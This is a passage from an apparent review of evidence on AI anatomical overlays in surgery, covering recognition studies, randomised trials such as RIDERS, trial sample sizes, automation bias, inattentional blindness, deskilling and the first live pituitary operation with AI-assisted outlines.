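4. Patients have fewer complications or recover better.

Even if AI guidance helps a surgeon recognise anatomy, it may not change the operation, and a changed operation may not improve the outcome. For example, a surgeon may recognise a nerve half a minute sooner and then dissect exactly as planned, or may change the dissection only in operations that would have gone well anyway.

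Most research tests the accuracy of AI guidance without testing whether it changes operations or outcomes. *Deep learning in real-time image-guided surgery* (2025) is a systematic review of 27 studies from 2017 to 2024, 24 of which measured diagnostic accuracy. It lists only one study as a randomised trial, Hollon's study of brain tumour images, and the result it gives for that trial is also an accuracy figure. Fewer than a quarter of the 27 studies reported a test on outside data, and only a few linked the software's output to outcomes that matter to patients. Some reported surgeons' approval, which was 95.7% for one gallbladder program, but surgeons can approve of an overlay that changes neither the operation nor its outcome. Studies during operations also tend to be small. *The Integration of Artificial Intelligence into Robotic Cancer Surgery* describes two, with 17 and 20 patients.

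### Recognising structures sooner

One of the bowel surgery studies that Cheang and colleagues collected compared how quickly software and surgeons found the ureter or nerves. The software was faster in 84% of cases when the surgeon lacked Japan's qualification in endoscopic surgery and in 66% when the surgeon had it. Because the study compared the software with surgeons, it does not show that a surgeon using the software would be faster.

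*Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Timing of Recurrent Laryngeal Nerve Recognition* tested whether AI helps trainees find these nerves sooner in recordings of robotic removal of the oesophagus. The surgeon has to spare the two nerves, which move the vocal cords. Eight trainees watched recordings of five operations with and without AI and indicated how confident they were that they had found the nerve. For the right nerve, they reached the first level of confidence after 134 seconds with AI and 178 without, and the second after 233 seconds with AI and 325 without. They also found the left nerve sooner with AI. A gain of a minute and a half could matter if the surgeon is already cutting nearby, but the trainees were only watching, and five recordings cover little of the variation between patients.

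The gain was smaller in stomach surgery. In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, Ishibayashi, Inaki and colleagues (2026) asked 20 surgeons to stop a recording once they were sure they had found the common hepatic artery. With AI, they did so 9.5 seconds sooner on average. They identified the artery correctly every time, with or without AI. In another experiment, according to EMJ's *AI Pelvic Lymph Node Dissection Improves Accuracy*, 36 surgeons viewed 640 half-second clips from pelvic operations, and AI improved their recognition of the anatomy. In a real operation, they would have longer to look and would know what came before.

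*Artificial intelligence-enhanced navigation for nerve recognition and surgical education* (Ryu, Imaizumi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind with Eureka, the Japanese overlay system, in 51 live operations on the left side of the bowel. The researchers connected Eureka to the video system. Once the supervising surgeon had recognised a nerve, they checked whether the trainee could see it too. If not, the trainee looked at the Eureka monitor. The study covered 101 scenarios, with fewer for the pelvic nerves.

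| Nerve | Trainee failed to recognise it | Recognised it after looking at Eureka |
|---|---|---|
| Right hypogastric | 44 of 101 (44%) | 19 of 44 (43%) |
| Left hypogastric | 27 of 101 (27%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| Right lumbar splanchnic | 32 of 101 (32%) | 29 of 32 (91%) |
| Left lumbar splanchnic | 44 of 101 (44%) | 39 of 44 (89%) |
| Pelvic visceral | 29 of 45 (64%) | 6 of 29 (21%) |

Altogether, Eureka helped in 106 of 176 failures, or 60%. It helped least with the pelvic nerves, which trainees missed most often. In some of the 106, the trainee might have seen the nerve on a second look at the ordinary monitor, but there was no control group to measure how often. The study also tested Eureka only where a supervisor had already found a nerve, so it could not measure how often the colour would lead a trainee to see a nerve where there was none.

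A randomised trial called ImNavi was designed to supply the missing control group. Its protocol, *Exploring the impact of an artificial intelligence-based intraoperative image navigation system*, describes a trial at a national cancer centre and two university hospitals in Japan, each of which performs more than 100 keyhole bowel operations a year. The researchers planned to enrol patients aged 18 to 80 who were due to have part of the left side of the bowel removed, and to assign equal numbers to surgery with and without AI navigation. The main outcome is how long the surgeon takes to recognise the ureter or a nerve after it first appears on the monitor. Secondary outcomes include injuries to these structures, other complications, blood loss, operating time, men's sexual function after a month, and the surgeon's confidence and fatigue.

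*A multicentre randomized controlled trial exploring the clinical usefulness* (Kitaguchi, Kosugi and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in the *British Journal of Surgery*. The article has no public abstract and the protocol contains no results, so only the design can be assessed here. The main outcome belongs on the second rung. It also somewhat favours the overlay, because a surgeon who sees a green line can name the ureter at once by reading the label. A shorter time therefore shows better recognition only if somebody confirms that the label was right. The injury counts could show little unless the trial was very large. At an injury rate of 1%, 300 patients would have about three ureter injuries.

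Researchers can also study rare injuries by showing recordings of them to many surgeons. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026) randomised 150 surgeons to watch five short recordings with or without Eureka's colours. Two recordings showed an injury to the ureter, one showed an injury to the pancreas, and two showed similar operations without an injury. The surgeons had to stop the recording when they thought something had gone wrong.

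With the overlay, 40% of surgeons recognised the first ureter injury and 51% the second, compared with 23% and 28% without it. The overlay made no clear difference for the pancreas (77% with it and 71% without), and surgeons who had it did not report significantly more injuries where there were none. Only 20% and 19% of surgeons with the overlay, and 5% and 4% without it, recognised the ureter injuries during the 10 or 18 seconds in which the operating surgeon was causing them. Many noticed the damage only afterwards, perhaps from signs such as leaking urine. Late recognition does not prevent the injury, but it can still help the patient because a surgeon can repair a ureter in the same operation.

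### Operating differently

Ishibayashi's group also tested whether AI changes where surgeons would cut. The 20 surgeons had led a median of only three stomach removals. They watched a scene from each of four operations and drew the line along which they would open the tissue beside the pancreas, then watched the same scene with AI colouring and drew the line again. Three experts scored the lines without knowing which had been drawn with AI. AI reduced the odds of an unsafe line by three quarters. If 40 lines in 100 had been unsafe without it, about 14 would have been unsafe with it.

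A badly placed line can expose the pancreas to heat or rough handling, so line placement is more closely tied to patient safety than recognition time is. But the surgeons always drew the line without AI first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the scene twice and reconsidering. The study could have measured this effect with a control group that saw the recording without AI both times. The result falls between the second and third rungs because the surgeons made a decision on a still image but did not operate.

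The hernia study by Mita, Mineta and colleagues (2026), *Intraoperative real-time recognition of dissectible layers by artificial intelligence*, examined real operations. One experienced Japanese surgeon repaired 54 groin hernias while using Eureka α, a program that colours connective tissue. Its colouring overlaps only moderately with experts' outlines. The researchers compared these operations with 454 from before the hospital introduced the program in May 2025, matching 53 patients from each period on age, sex, weight, type of hernia and other illnesses. The average operation took 38.5 minutes with AI and 49.2 without, and each group had two complications.

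The study's design cannot show that the software caused the saving of more than a fifth in operating time. The earlier operations go back to February 2020, and the matching did not take dates into account. A surgeon who does hundreds of repairs with the same team is likely to get faster, and Mita and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out. The standard deviation of operating times also fell from 16 minutes to 6, perhaps because the overlay helped with the difficult cases or because the team had settled into a routine. Comparing the last 50 operations before May 2025 with the first 50 after it would remove some of the doubt. The equal complication counts offer little reassurance about safety, since two complications in 53 patients are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 13%.

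Surgeons have more experience with scan-based overlays in kidney and prostate surgery. UroToday's *AUA 2026* (2026) summarises a lecture by Cacciamani, whose team pooled studies of these overlays in urology. Overlay use was associated with less time with blood flow to the whole kidney cut off and fewer accidental cuts into the kidney's urine-collecting channels, with no sign of worse cancer control. These are third-rung results, but the studies differed widely and some were retrospective, so surgeons may have chosen the overlay for patients who were easier to treat.

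### The RIDERS trial

The best evidence on whether AI guidance changes operations and outcomes comes from a randomised trial led from Turin, *Artificial Intelligence 3D Augmented Reality–guided Robotic Prostatectomy Versus Cognitive MRI Intervention* (Porpiglia, Checcucci and colleagues, 2025). The trial enrolled 133 men whose MRI showed prostate cancer bulging against the edge of the gland or growing through it. All had robotic surgery that spared the nerves beside the prostate. The surgeon relied on ordinary MRI pictures for 84 of the men, while for the other 49, AI helped align a 3D model of the prostate and tumour with the live video.

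After sparing the nerves, the surgeon removed a small piece of tissue from the spot beside them where tumour was most likely to remain. The surgeon judged where this spot was from the scan in the MRI group and used the overlay as a guide in the other group.

| Outcome | 3D overlay (49 men) | MRI only (84 men) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour in the extra tissue | 52% | 13% | 0.001 |
| Positive margins overall | 22% | 39% | 0.047 |
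| Radiotherapy after surgery | 18% | 35% | 0.046 |
| Continent after 12 months | 91% | 71% | 0.03 |

The removed prostates had positive margins (tumour at the cut surface) about equally often in both groups (p = 0.8), so the overlay does not seem to have helped surgeons cut round the tumour more cleanly. It helped them find and remove tumour left beside the nerves. Guidance could plausibly change an operation in this way, and the large difference in the extra tissue supports this explanation.

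The benefits to patients are less certain. About 11 of 49 men in the overlay group had positive margins, compared with 33 of 84 in the other group. One more positive margin in the overlay group would have raised the p-value from 0.047 to about 0.08. Doctors consider the margins when deciding whether to offer radiotherapy, so its lower use in the overlay group is not independent confirmation of a benefit. The difference in continence is harder to explain, since every patient had nerve-sparing surgery and erections recovered similarly in both groups. Radiotherapy can worsen continence, but even if it had made every additional man who received it incontinent, that would account for only about 17 of the 20 percentage points.

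Cancer recurrence, measured by a rise in the blood marker PSA, was also similar, although a year is early for a difference to appear. Porpiglia and colleagues call for longer follow-up. The trial compared a package (the 3D model, its display over the video and the AI alignment) with flat MRI pictures, so it cannot show how much the AI added. A surgeon who aligned the same model by hand might have found the same tumour.

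### Why proof of fewer injuries is scarce

Positive margins are common enough for a trial of 133 men to detect a large difference. Bile duct injuries are not. The number of patients needed in each arm of a trial is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is the injury rate without the overlay and *p*₂ the rate with it. The value 1.96 sets the risk of declaring a difference when there is none at 5%. The value 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of patients rises steeply as the difference shrinks, because the formula divides by its square.

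The rates in this table are illustrative, not measurements of any product:

| Outcome | Without overlay | With overlay | Patients in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bile duct injury, halved | 0.3% | 0.15% | about 16,000 |
| Bile duct injury, reduced by a quarter | 0.3% | 0.225% | about 73,000 |
| Ureter injury, halved | 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| Near miss at the bile duct, halved | 3% | 1.5% | about 1,500 |
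| Critical View of Safety properly achieved | 15% | 25% | about 250 |

Even with 16,000 patients in each arm, the trial would compare only about 48 injuries in one arm with 24 in the other. Halving the injury rate is also an optimistic target for software that only gives advice. If the trial excluded patients with severe inflammation, as the approved use of EIRL Surgery LC does, the injury rate would probably be lower. Detecting a halving from 0.2% would take about 23,500 patients in each arm.

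Fifty hospitals that each removed 300 gallbladders a year could finish the smallest version of such a trial in just over two years if every patient joined. But developers update their programs, so the result might apply to a version that nobody uses any more. Surgeons may also learn from the overlay and then do better in operations without it, which would hide part of its benefit. Randomising whole hospitals instead of patients reduces that problem but requires even more patients, because results within a hospital tend to be similar.

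Trials need to be large even when the complication is much more common. In *Indocyanine green fluorescence imaging in prevention of colorectal anastomotic leakage*, Rinne, Huhta and colleagues (2025) randomised 1,136 bowel procedures. Leaks followed 5.8% of procedures with dye imaging and 7.9% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. Confirming a difference of that size would take about 2,300 procedures in each arm, four times as many as this trial had.

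### Near misses, rated videos and registries

Researchers can make trials smaller by counting a substitute outcome that is more common than injuries. The substitute must predict injuries, and any change the overlay makes to it must lead to a matching change in injuries. Evidence that the substitute predicts injuries is easier to get, and people often mistake it for evidence that changing the substitute changes injuries.

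A **near miss** might be a clip that the surgeon places on the main bile duct and removes before cutting. If near misses happened in 3% of operations, a trial that counted them would need about a tenth as many patients as one that counted injuries. However, a near miss is an error that somebody caught, so an overlay could halve near misses without affecting the errors that surgeons never notice. Surgeons also report near misses inconsistently, and they may report more when they start using a new warning system because they are watching for them.

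**Errors rated on video** can be counted without relying on the surgeon's own report, and raters need not know whether the surgeon had AI if their recording omits the colours. In the study of GoNoGoNet's zones described earlier, one such error, dissecting outside the safe zone, was more common in operations that ended in a bile duct injury. Cedars-Sinai's *AI Analyzes Surgical Technique to Improve Prostate Cancer Care* (2026) describes a program that links particular movements during nerve-sparing surgery to the recovery of sexual function. But the surgeons who make those movements may also select patients better or handle tissue more gently, so teaching them to others may not produce the same recovery.

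Several people need to rate each video. In Ishibayashi's experiment, the reliability of the scores (where 1 is perfect) was 0.64 for a single expert and 0.84 for the average of three. A trial of the Critical View of Safety with 500 operations would need 1,500 ratings if three experts rated each operation.

Software could do some of this work, but an early attempt fell short of surgeons' expectations. The Operating Room Black Box records video, sound and patient data during surgery and analyses them for errors and teamwork, but it gives no live guidance. For *Expectations vs Reality of an Intraoperative Artificial Intelligence Intervention*, Thornton and colleagues interviewed 30 surgeons and 17 people who led the system's introduction at three large academic centres. Maikhuri (2026), in *Gaps Between Surgeon Expectations and Real-World Effects of Intraoperative Artificial Intelligence*, reports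 that 57% of the surgeons were neutral about the system, 37% favourable and 7% negative. Interviewees said that the AI needed much more training before they could use it, that getting data on an operation was slow, and that the system had little ability to predict complications. Courtney Balentine, who co-wrote the study, said in HCPLive's *Bringing AI to the OR* that linking behaviour in the operating room to patients' outcomes will take many cases and data from several institutions.

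**Registries**, which record operations and complications across many hospitals, can supply those numbers. But surgeons choose when to use the overlay, so the patients treated with and without it may differ. Suppose the overlay has no effect, and the injury rate is 0.2% in routine patients and 0.8% in those with severe inflammation. If severe inflammation affects 5% of the patients treated with the overlay and 20% of the others, the registry's injury rates will be 0.23% with the overlay and 0.32% without it. The overlay would appear to prevent more than a quarter of injuries. Researchers can correct for inflammation if surgeons record its severity reliably, but not for differences that nobody records.

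A health system could avoid much of this bias by introducing the overlay at its hospitals in random order and using the registry to count injuries before and after each start date. Hospitals still waiting for the overlay would show whether injury rates were changing anyway, a comparison the hernia study lacked. The method still needs tens of thousands of patients, but the hospitals would treat and record most of them in any case.

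### Whether earlier recognition is enough

People who want to use overlays now can argue that waiting for proof of better outcomes exposes patients to injuries that overlays might prevent. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2022) cites estimates that bile duct injury triples the risk of dying within a year and costs the United States about a billion dollars annually. Most of these injuries begin with a surgeon misreading the anatomy, so software that improves recognition addresses their main cause. Recognizing an injury earlier also helps. In one of the recordings shown to the 150 surgeons, the patient had a burned ureter, which the surgical team did not discover until two days after the operation.

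Some worthwhile benefits are also too small for any realistic trial to detect. In a million gallbladder operations with an injury rate of 0.3%, an overlay that prevented one injury in ten would prevent 300 injuries. A trial would need about 500,000 patients in each arm to show this. Requiring such a trial would in effect permanently rule out a modest improvement in safety.

If the overlay misled surgeons and caused 300 additional injuries, a trial would be no better at detecting that harm than an equal benefit. Anyone arguing for adopting an overlay without outcome data therefore needs another reason to expect more benefit than harm, and earlier recognition is only part of such a reason.

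Suppose that an overlay prevents one injury in every 1,000 operations but labels the duct wrongly in one operation in five. If surgeons follow just one of the resulting 200 wrong labels into an injury that would not otherwise have happened, the overlay has no net benefit. Recognition studies provide almost no evidence on how often this happens because they mostly measure how surgeons respond when the software is right. Ryu and colleagues' video study provides weak evidence that an overlay might hinder recognition. Surgeons with the Japanese qualification recognised the pancreas injury less often with the overlay (70%) than without it (85%). With only 53 such surgeons, this difference could easily be due to chance, but the colours could also have distracted them.

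Colonoscopy shows that better detection can long precede evidence of better outcomes. Researchers have tested software that marks polyps on live video in many randomised trials. Cheang and colleagues describe one in which the share of patients with a detected adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer, rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. In an American study, however, most of the additional finds were tiny polyps or types of little importance. Doctors do not know how many of the additional finds would have caused harm, and long-term evidence that the software prevents cancer is still lacking.

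The amount of evidence required should depend on how the surgeon uses the label. When a trainee uses Eureka to find a nerve that the supervisor has already identified, a wrong label does little harm and the trainee may learn something, so the recognition results are a reasonable basis for using Eureka this way. A surgeon who relies on an overlay to choose which duct to clip needs evidence that following it leads to fewer injuries, and no study has yet provided that evidence.

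## How surgeons use, ignore and over-trust advice

An accurate overlay helps the patient only if the surgeon follows it when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. A surgeon removing a gallbladder can fail to do this in several ways. Psychologists have studied these failures mostly outside surgery.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine over other available evidence, either by following its output or by missing what it does not flag. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation. A surgeon shows this bias by clipping a tube that the overlay colours as the cystic duct even though it looks too wide, or by cutting through uncoloured tissue without looking for a duct there. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* predicts that time pressure and numbers that look more exact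 than the data behind them will make the bias worse in surgery.

The opposite error is under-use, in which the surgeon ignores a correct label, perhaps after several false alarms, or never turns the overlay on. This also matters because unaided judgment can be poor. In the gallbladder pilot study *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, trainees without AI identified the surface of the gallbladder with only 62% accuracy, despite five or six years of postgraduate experience.

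Anchoring means staying too close to a first judgment after better evidence arrives. If the overlay labels the tube before the surgeon has formed an opinion, the surgeon may interpret later signs to fit that label. But surgeons can also anchor on their own first impression and dismiss a correct warning.

A label can narrow a surgeon's attention and do harm even when it is correct. A surgeon following the coloured edge of the duct may not notice bleeding in plain view a centimetre away. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and a more accurate program would not prevent it.

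Trying to prevent one of these errors can make another more likely. For example, telling surgeons about wrong labels may reduce automation bias but lead them to ignore correct labels.

### Who gains from an outline

Some of the most direct surgical experiments come from a group at University College London and the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery, which studies operations on pituitary tumours. The pituitary gland lies under the brain, just below the optic nerves, in a bony hollow called the sella. The surgeon passes an endoscope through the nose and opens the bone in front of the gland. The carotid arteries, which supply the brain, run on either side, so the surgeon has to know where the sella ends.

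In *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery*, Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people to outline the sella on six still images. Each participant first drew alone, then saw the AI's outline on top of their own and could change their drawing. The researchers compared the drawings with an outline that trainees had drawn and two consultants had corrected.

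| Group (six people each) | Dice alone | Dice with AI | Outlines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 0.662 | 0.789 | 25 of 36 |
| Junior trainees | 0.721 | 0.801 | 25 of 36 |
| Intermediate trainees | 0.716 | 0.763 | 12 of 36 |
| Experts | 0.734 | 0.745 | 14 of 36 |

Students improved most with the AI's help and experts least. The AI also made some outlines worse, lowering students' scores on 22% of images and experts' scores on 17%. Only the broad pattern is reliable, because the published counts do not fully agree. Experts changed 39% of their outlines, but their scores changed on 53% of images.

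With the AI, students scored higher than experts, though they can hardly have known the anatomy better. The network alone scored 0.791 on a held-out set of images, according to The Next Web's *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind*. The students scored almost the same, 0.789, so they may largely have copied its outline. The network had learned from outlines made in the same way as the reference, so anyone who copied it would tend to score well. An expert who drew the border slightly differently would lose points without necessarily being wrong.

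Outlining the sella too large is more dangerous than outlining it too small, because the excess may cover a carotid artery. With the AI, this kind of error fell from 24.6% to 19.8% on average, but experts hardly improved (24.0% to 23.2%). The study had no control group that looked at the images twice without AI, so some of the gain may have come from the second look. The researchers had also chosen clear images.

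A later preprint from the group, *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery*, reports a test closer to a real operation. Nineteen neurosurgeons removed simulated tumours with and without AI, in random order and at least two weeks apart. Their average score for technical skill was 19.8 with AI and 17.3 without. The preprint attributes this gain mainly to the 15 trainees, who went from 16.6 to 19.2, and calls the four experts' performance stable. But those averages imply that the experts went from about 20 to about 22, nearly as large a gain, and four experts are too few to show whether the benefit depends on experience.

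The surgeons also rated their workload higher with AI, at an average of 26.4 compared with 22.3 without it. That makes sense, because even a helpful outline is one more thing to look at and judge.

### When the advice is wrong

To study automation bias, researchers have to give wrong advice on purpose, because an experiment with mostly good advice reveals little about it. The clearest study of this kind comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the usual scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. In fact the researchers had prepared the suggestions, which were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

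Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience offered some protection, but very experienced readers' accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often advice can be wrong before it does more harm than good. Suppose that an inexperienced reader working alone would get 70% right. If the advice is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the reader's accuracy with it is

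79.7% − 59.9% × *e*

This falls below 70% once *e* exceeds about 16%. That break-even point depends on the assumed 70%, and real products may be wrong less than 30% of the time, the error rate in the second part of the experiment.

The results may not carry over to surgery. A surgeon who doubts a label can dissect further or look from another angle, whereas a radiologist categorizing an image cannot uncover more tissue. But a surgeon may also have to decide while the patient is bleeding, a pressure the radiologists did not face.

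*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a rare study of how surgeons judge wrong advice, although it tested written answers rather than overlays. Leon and colleagues asked surgeons to rate language models' answers to 15 complex heart surgery cases, then showed them experts' answers. The surgeons changed 7.6% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6% from unfavourable to favourable, so they had been too generous more often than too harsh. Surgeons might read an answer more critically if they were about to act on it.

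Researchers have not yet tested how many surgeons would clip the main bile duct if the software wrongly coloured it as the cystic duct. They could do this safely with recordings or a simulator.

### What surgeons miss beside the overlay

The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* summarises warnings from other fields. Drivers with information projected into their view were less likely to see pedestrians crossing the road. Pilots with head-mounted displays kept closer to their flight path but more often missed critical, unexpected events. The review found four papers that tested for the same effect with surgical displays.

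In 2013 Dixon and colleagues published *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*, an experiment in which 32 surgeons and trainees guided an endoscope to a target in a cadaver. Fifteen of them, chosen at random, saw outlines of the anatomy drawn over the video, and the other 17 saw ordinary video. The researchers had placed a metal screw and the signs of a serious complication near the target without telling the participants.

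Of the 15 participants with the overlay, none noticed the complication and one noticed the screw. Of the 17 without it, seven noticed the complication and seven noticed the screw. But the overlay group was more accurate at the assigned task, ending a median of 2.1 mm from the target instead of 4.1 mm, so an experiment that measured only accuracy would have favoured the overlay.

Even without the overlay, ten of the 17 missed the complication. The outlines also came from a scan, not from AI analysing the video, so the size of the effect may differ for current products. But the explanation, that a drawn line attracts the eye, seems general. An overlay may also disturb a trained habit of searching. Ryu and colleagues speculate that this is why qualified surgeons in their video study recognised a pancreas injury less often with colours on the screen.

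### Detection after AI is switched off

Surgeons who rely on labels for years might become worse at finding structures themselves. Nobody seems to have measured this directly in surgery, where few people have used overlays for long. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps while a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, doctors used the software or worked without it depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before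 and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

One reading is that the doctors had lost some of their skill. There are several reasons for doubt:

- The study compared two periods and did not randomise doctors to use AI or work without it. Patients or working conditions may have changed between the periods.
- The centres did many more examinations after the introduction, about 1,380 with and without AI against 795 before. Doctors may have been more tired or hurried.
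- Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, less than they had found without it before. That would be odd if the only change were a loss of unaided skill, because the software should have made up for much of it.
- Three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may simply have searched less carefully because they had become used to a machine pointing things out.

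This last explanation is only partly reassuring. A habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but a patient examined without AI faces the same risk of a missed polyp either way. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also advises interpreting the result cautiously.

Other evidence points the opposite way. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at six endoscopists, some of whom had trained with AI, and found that this training improved the quality of their later independent work. With only six people, individual talent could explain the difference. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which presents a Norwegian trial, notes that there has been little evidence on whether endoscopists gain or lose skill over time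 with AI.

The two kinds of evidence need not conflict. A beginner may learn from the AI's marks what a polyp looks like, while an expert has little left to learn and may search less thoroughly. If that also holds for surgery, an overlay could help a trainee learn to find the cystic duct but make a consultant less careful about confirming it.

### What surgeons ask for

*Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?* (Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 53 surgeons, run from Utrecht. The surgeons saw pairs of still images from robotic operations on the oesophagus, one plain and one with an AI display, and rated how useful five AI functions would be.

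| Function | Mean usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Recognising anatomy | 4.57 |
| Detecting structures at risk | 4.45 |
| Answering questions about the image | 3.94 |
| Guiding decisions | 3.51 |
| Recognising the step of the operation | 3.36 |

The surgeons were therefore more interested in software that labels anatomy than in software that recommends what to do. But a label on a duct can determine whether a surgeon clips it, so preferring labels does not protect surgeons from automation bias.

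About three quarters of the surgeons (75.5%) said they would feel confident relying on clinically validated AI tools. But 83% rated their knowledge of AI as average or lower, and 79% had never used it during an operation, so most were predicting how they would feel. Confidence did not differ significantly with experience, but each group had only 15 to 21 surgeons, so the comparison could detect only large differences.

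The sample limits how far these results apply to surgeons in general. Badaloni and colleagues recruited first at a course on keyhole surgery in Utrecht and then asked participants to pass the survey on to colleagues, which probably favoured people interested in new technology. Respondents came from 19 countries, but 45% worked in South America and 43% in Europe. Only one worked in Asia, although Japan has approved several overlays. Only 12 of the 53 respondents usually operated with a robot. They also judged still pictures, which do not lag, flicker or cover up bleeding as live overlays can.

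### Four ways to deliver advice

The same outline leaves the surgeon with different work depending on how it reaches them.

| Delivery | Example | What it leaves to the surgeon | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate screen | EIRL Surgery LC | Looking away and finding the same spot on the main picture | The surgeon does not look |
| Overlay on the operating view | SurVis-Pel at a robot console | Judging the tissue through and around the colour | Narrowed attention and automation bias |
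| Display on request | The London pituitary system | Deciding when help is needed | A surgeon who is confidently wrong does not ask |
| Alert | Medtronic's Instrument Exit Point | Finding the cause and deciding whether it matters | False alarms, or treating silence as safety |

Dixon's group compared the first two directly in a second experiment, *Inattentional blindness increased with augmented reality surgical navigation* (2014). Fifty surgeons and senior trainees did a similar exercise on a cadaver. Half saw the outlines on the main picture, and the others saw them on a second monitor. Eight of the 25 people in the overlay group noticed the unexpected foreign object, compared with 15 of 25 in the other group. Speed and accuracy were about the same. The difference in noticing the object is only just larger than chance would easily produce, but it favours keeping the outlines off the main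 picture.

A separate screen can also cause errors, because the surgeon has to transfer the duct's position from one picture to the other and may confuse two pale tubes that lie close together. Participants in Dixon's experiments did not have to tell two such tubes apart.

Neurosurgeons seem to prefer control over the display. In *Optimising the Usability of AI Driven Augmented Reality Displays of Critical Structures*, 38 of them ranked designs in a web-based prototype. They preferred outlines to filled areas, wanted to switch the display on themselves, and wanted the drawing to appear beneath the instrument instead of over it. These preferences don't establish how well surgeons would perform with the designs, since Dixon's participants might also have liked the overlay that made them miss a complication.

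Showing advice only on request reduces distraction, but it depends on the surgeon having doubts. A surgeon misled by the visual illusion behind most bile duct injuries has no reason to request advice. For gallbladder surgery, a system that shows advice on request would therefore also need a compulsory check before the first clip.

Surgeons can receive alerts they have not asked for. A narrow example is Instrument Exit Point, which alerts surgeons using the Hugo robot when an instrument has left the camera's view. Medtronic calls it the company's first real-time AI application and runs it on a computer platform called Touch Surgery Aide. The alert matters because an unseen instrument can injure tissue. It involves no assessment of the tissue, and the surgeon can usually check it at once by moving the camera or bringing the instrument back.

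An alert such as "this may be the main bile duct" would be harder to handle, because the surgeon would have to interrupt the operation and dissect further to check it. Success with instrument alerts therefore gives little reason to expect success with anatomical ones.

### The London operation and trial

In August 2026 University College London Hospitals said it had made the first use of AI to support a neurosurgeon "in real time during live surgery" (Paone, 2026, *UK hospital touts ‘first use’ of AI to support neurosurgeon*). In May, surgeons had removed an 11 mm pituitary tumour that threatened the sight of a 48-year-old man. His sight recovered quickly, but as brainstrust, a charity for people with brain tumours, points out, one successful case cannot show that the AI contributed to the result.

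The Next Web noted that the announcement did not give the trial's name, size or design. The hospital's registered trial of such a system is NCT07568366, and Syfrah (2026) reproduces its record. According to the record, the output appears on tablets for trainees and nurses "rather than the lead surgeon", so they can follow the anatomy and anticipate the next step without the surgeon having to stop and explain. The plan was to treat about six patients to test feasibility, then 20 to 30 to refine the system and look at early safety.

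The operation was almost certainly part of the trial. *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight patients at the same hospital under that trial number. The first was a 48-year-old man with a tumour of at least 10 mm. The patient in the news told Euronews (2026) that he had been asked to be the first in the world. The registered start date of 1 June does not count against the match, because it was an estimate made before the operation. No source identifies him as the first patient in the paper, so this is an inference.

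The accounts differ on who received the advice. In the paper, the outlines appeared not on tablets but on the endoscopy equipment's second monitor, which stayed off until the surgical team pressed a foot pedal. The main picture never changed. Three surgeons, including the lead surgeon, and a nurse interacted with the system. Khan and colleagues describe it as a training and educational tool at this stage, not as primary decision support, so the phrase "support a neurosurgeon" suggests a larger role than the paper does.

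News reports also said that the AI helped the team identify nerves and blood vessels. If the first patient in the paper is the man in the news, the program could not have outlined them for him, because that version marked only the sella. Worse, part of its outline lay over a carotid artery, the structure that the surgeon most needed to avoid, and so marked it as safe to enter.

The mistake did no harm. The surgeon was using the system at a stage when the team also routinely used image guidance and an ultrasound probe that detects blood flow, so the surgeon had other evidence of where the artery lay. A surgeon who depended on the outline might not have noticed the error.

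The team had trained the network on 2,157 images from 110 patients. In a test on 13 patients held back from an earlier round of training, its Dice score was 0.86 for the sella and 0.22 for the carotid arteries. It found only about 14% of the area the experts had marked as carotid. The researchers retrained it between operations and added carotid outlines from the fourth patient onwards. In that patient, the network marked only the centre of the artery's bulge in the bone. In the sixth, who had already had two operations through the nose, the outlines of both structures were only partly correct. Carotid outlines also flickered, and instruments distorted the display.

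The same fault stopped the computer from starting in two of the eight operations, and the surgeons worked without it. In the other six, the researchers recorded no significant distraction and no complication caused by the AI. A preprint version from June, *Computer Vision for Real-Time Anatomical Navigation in Neurosurgery*, had reported four successful uses in six patients.

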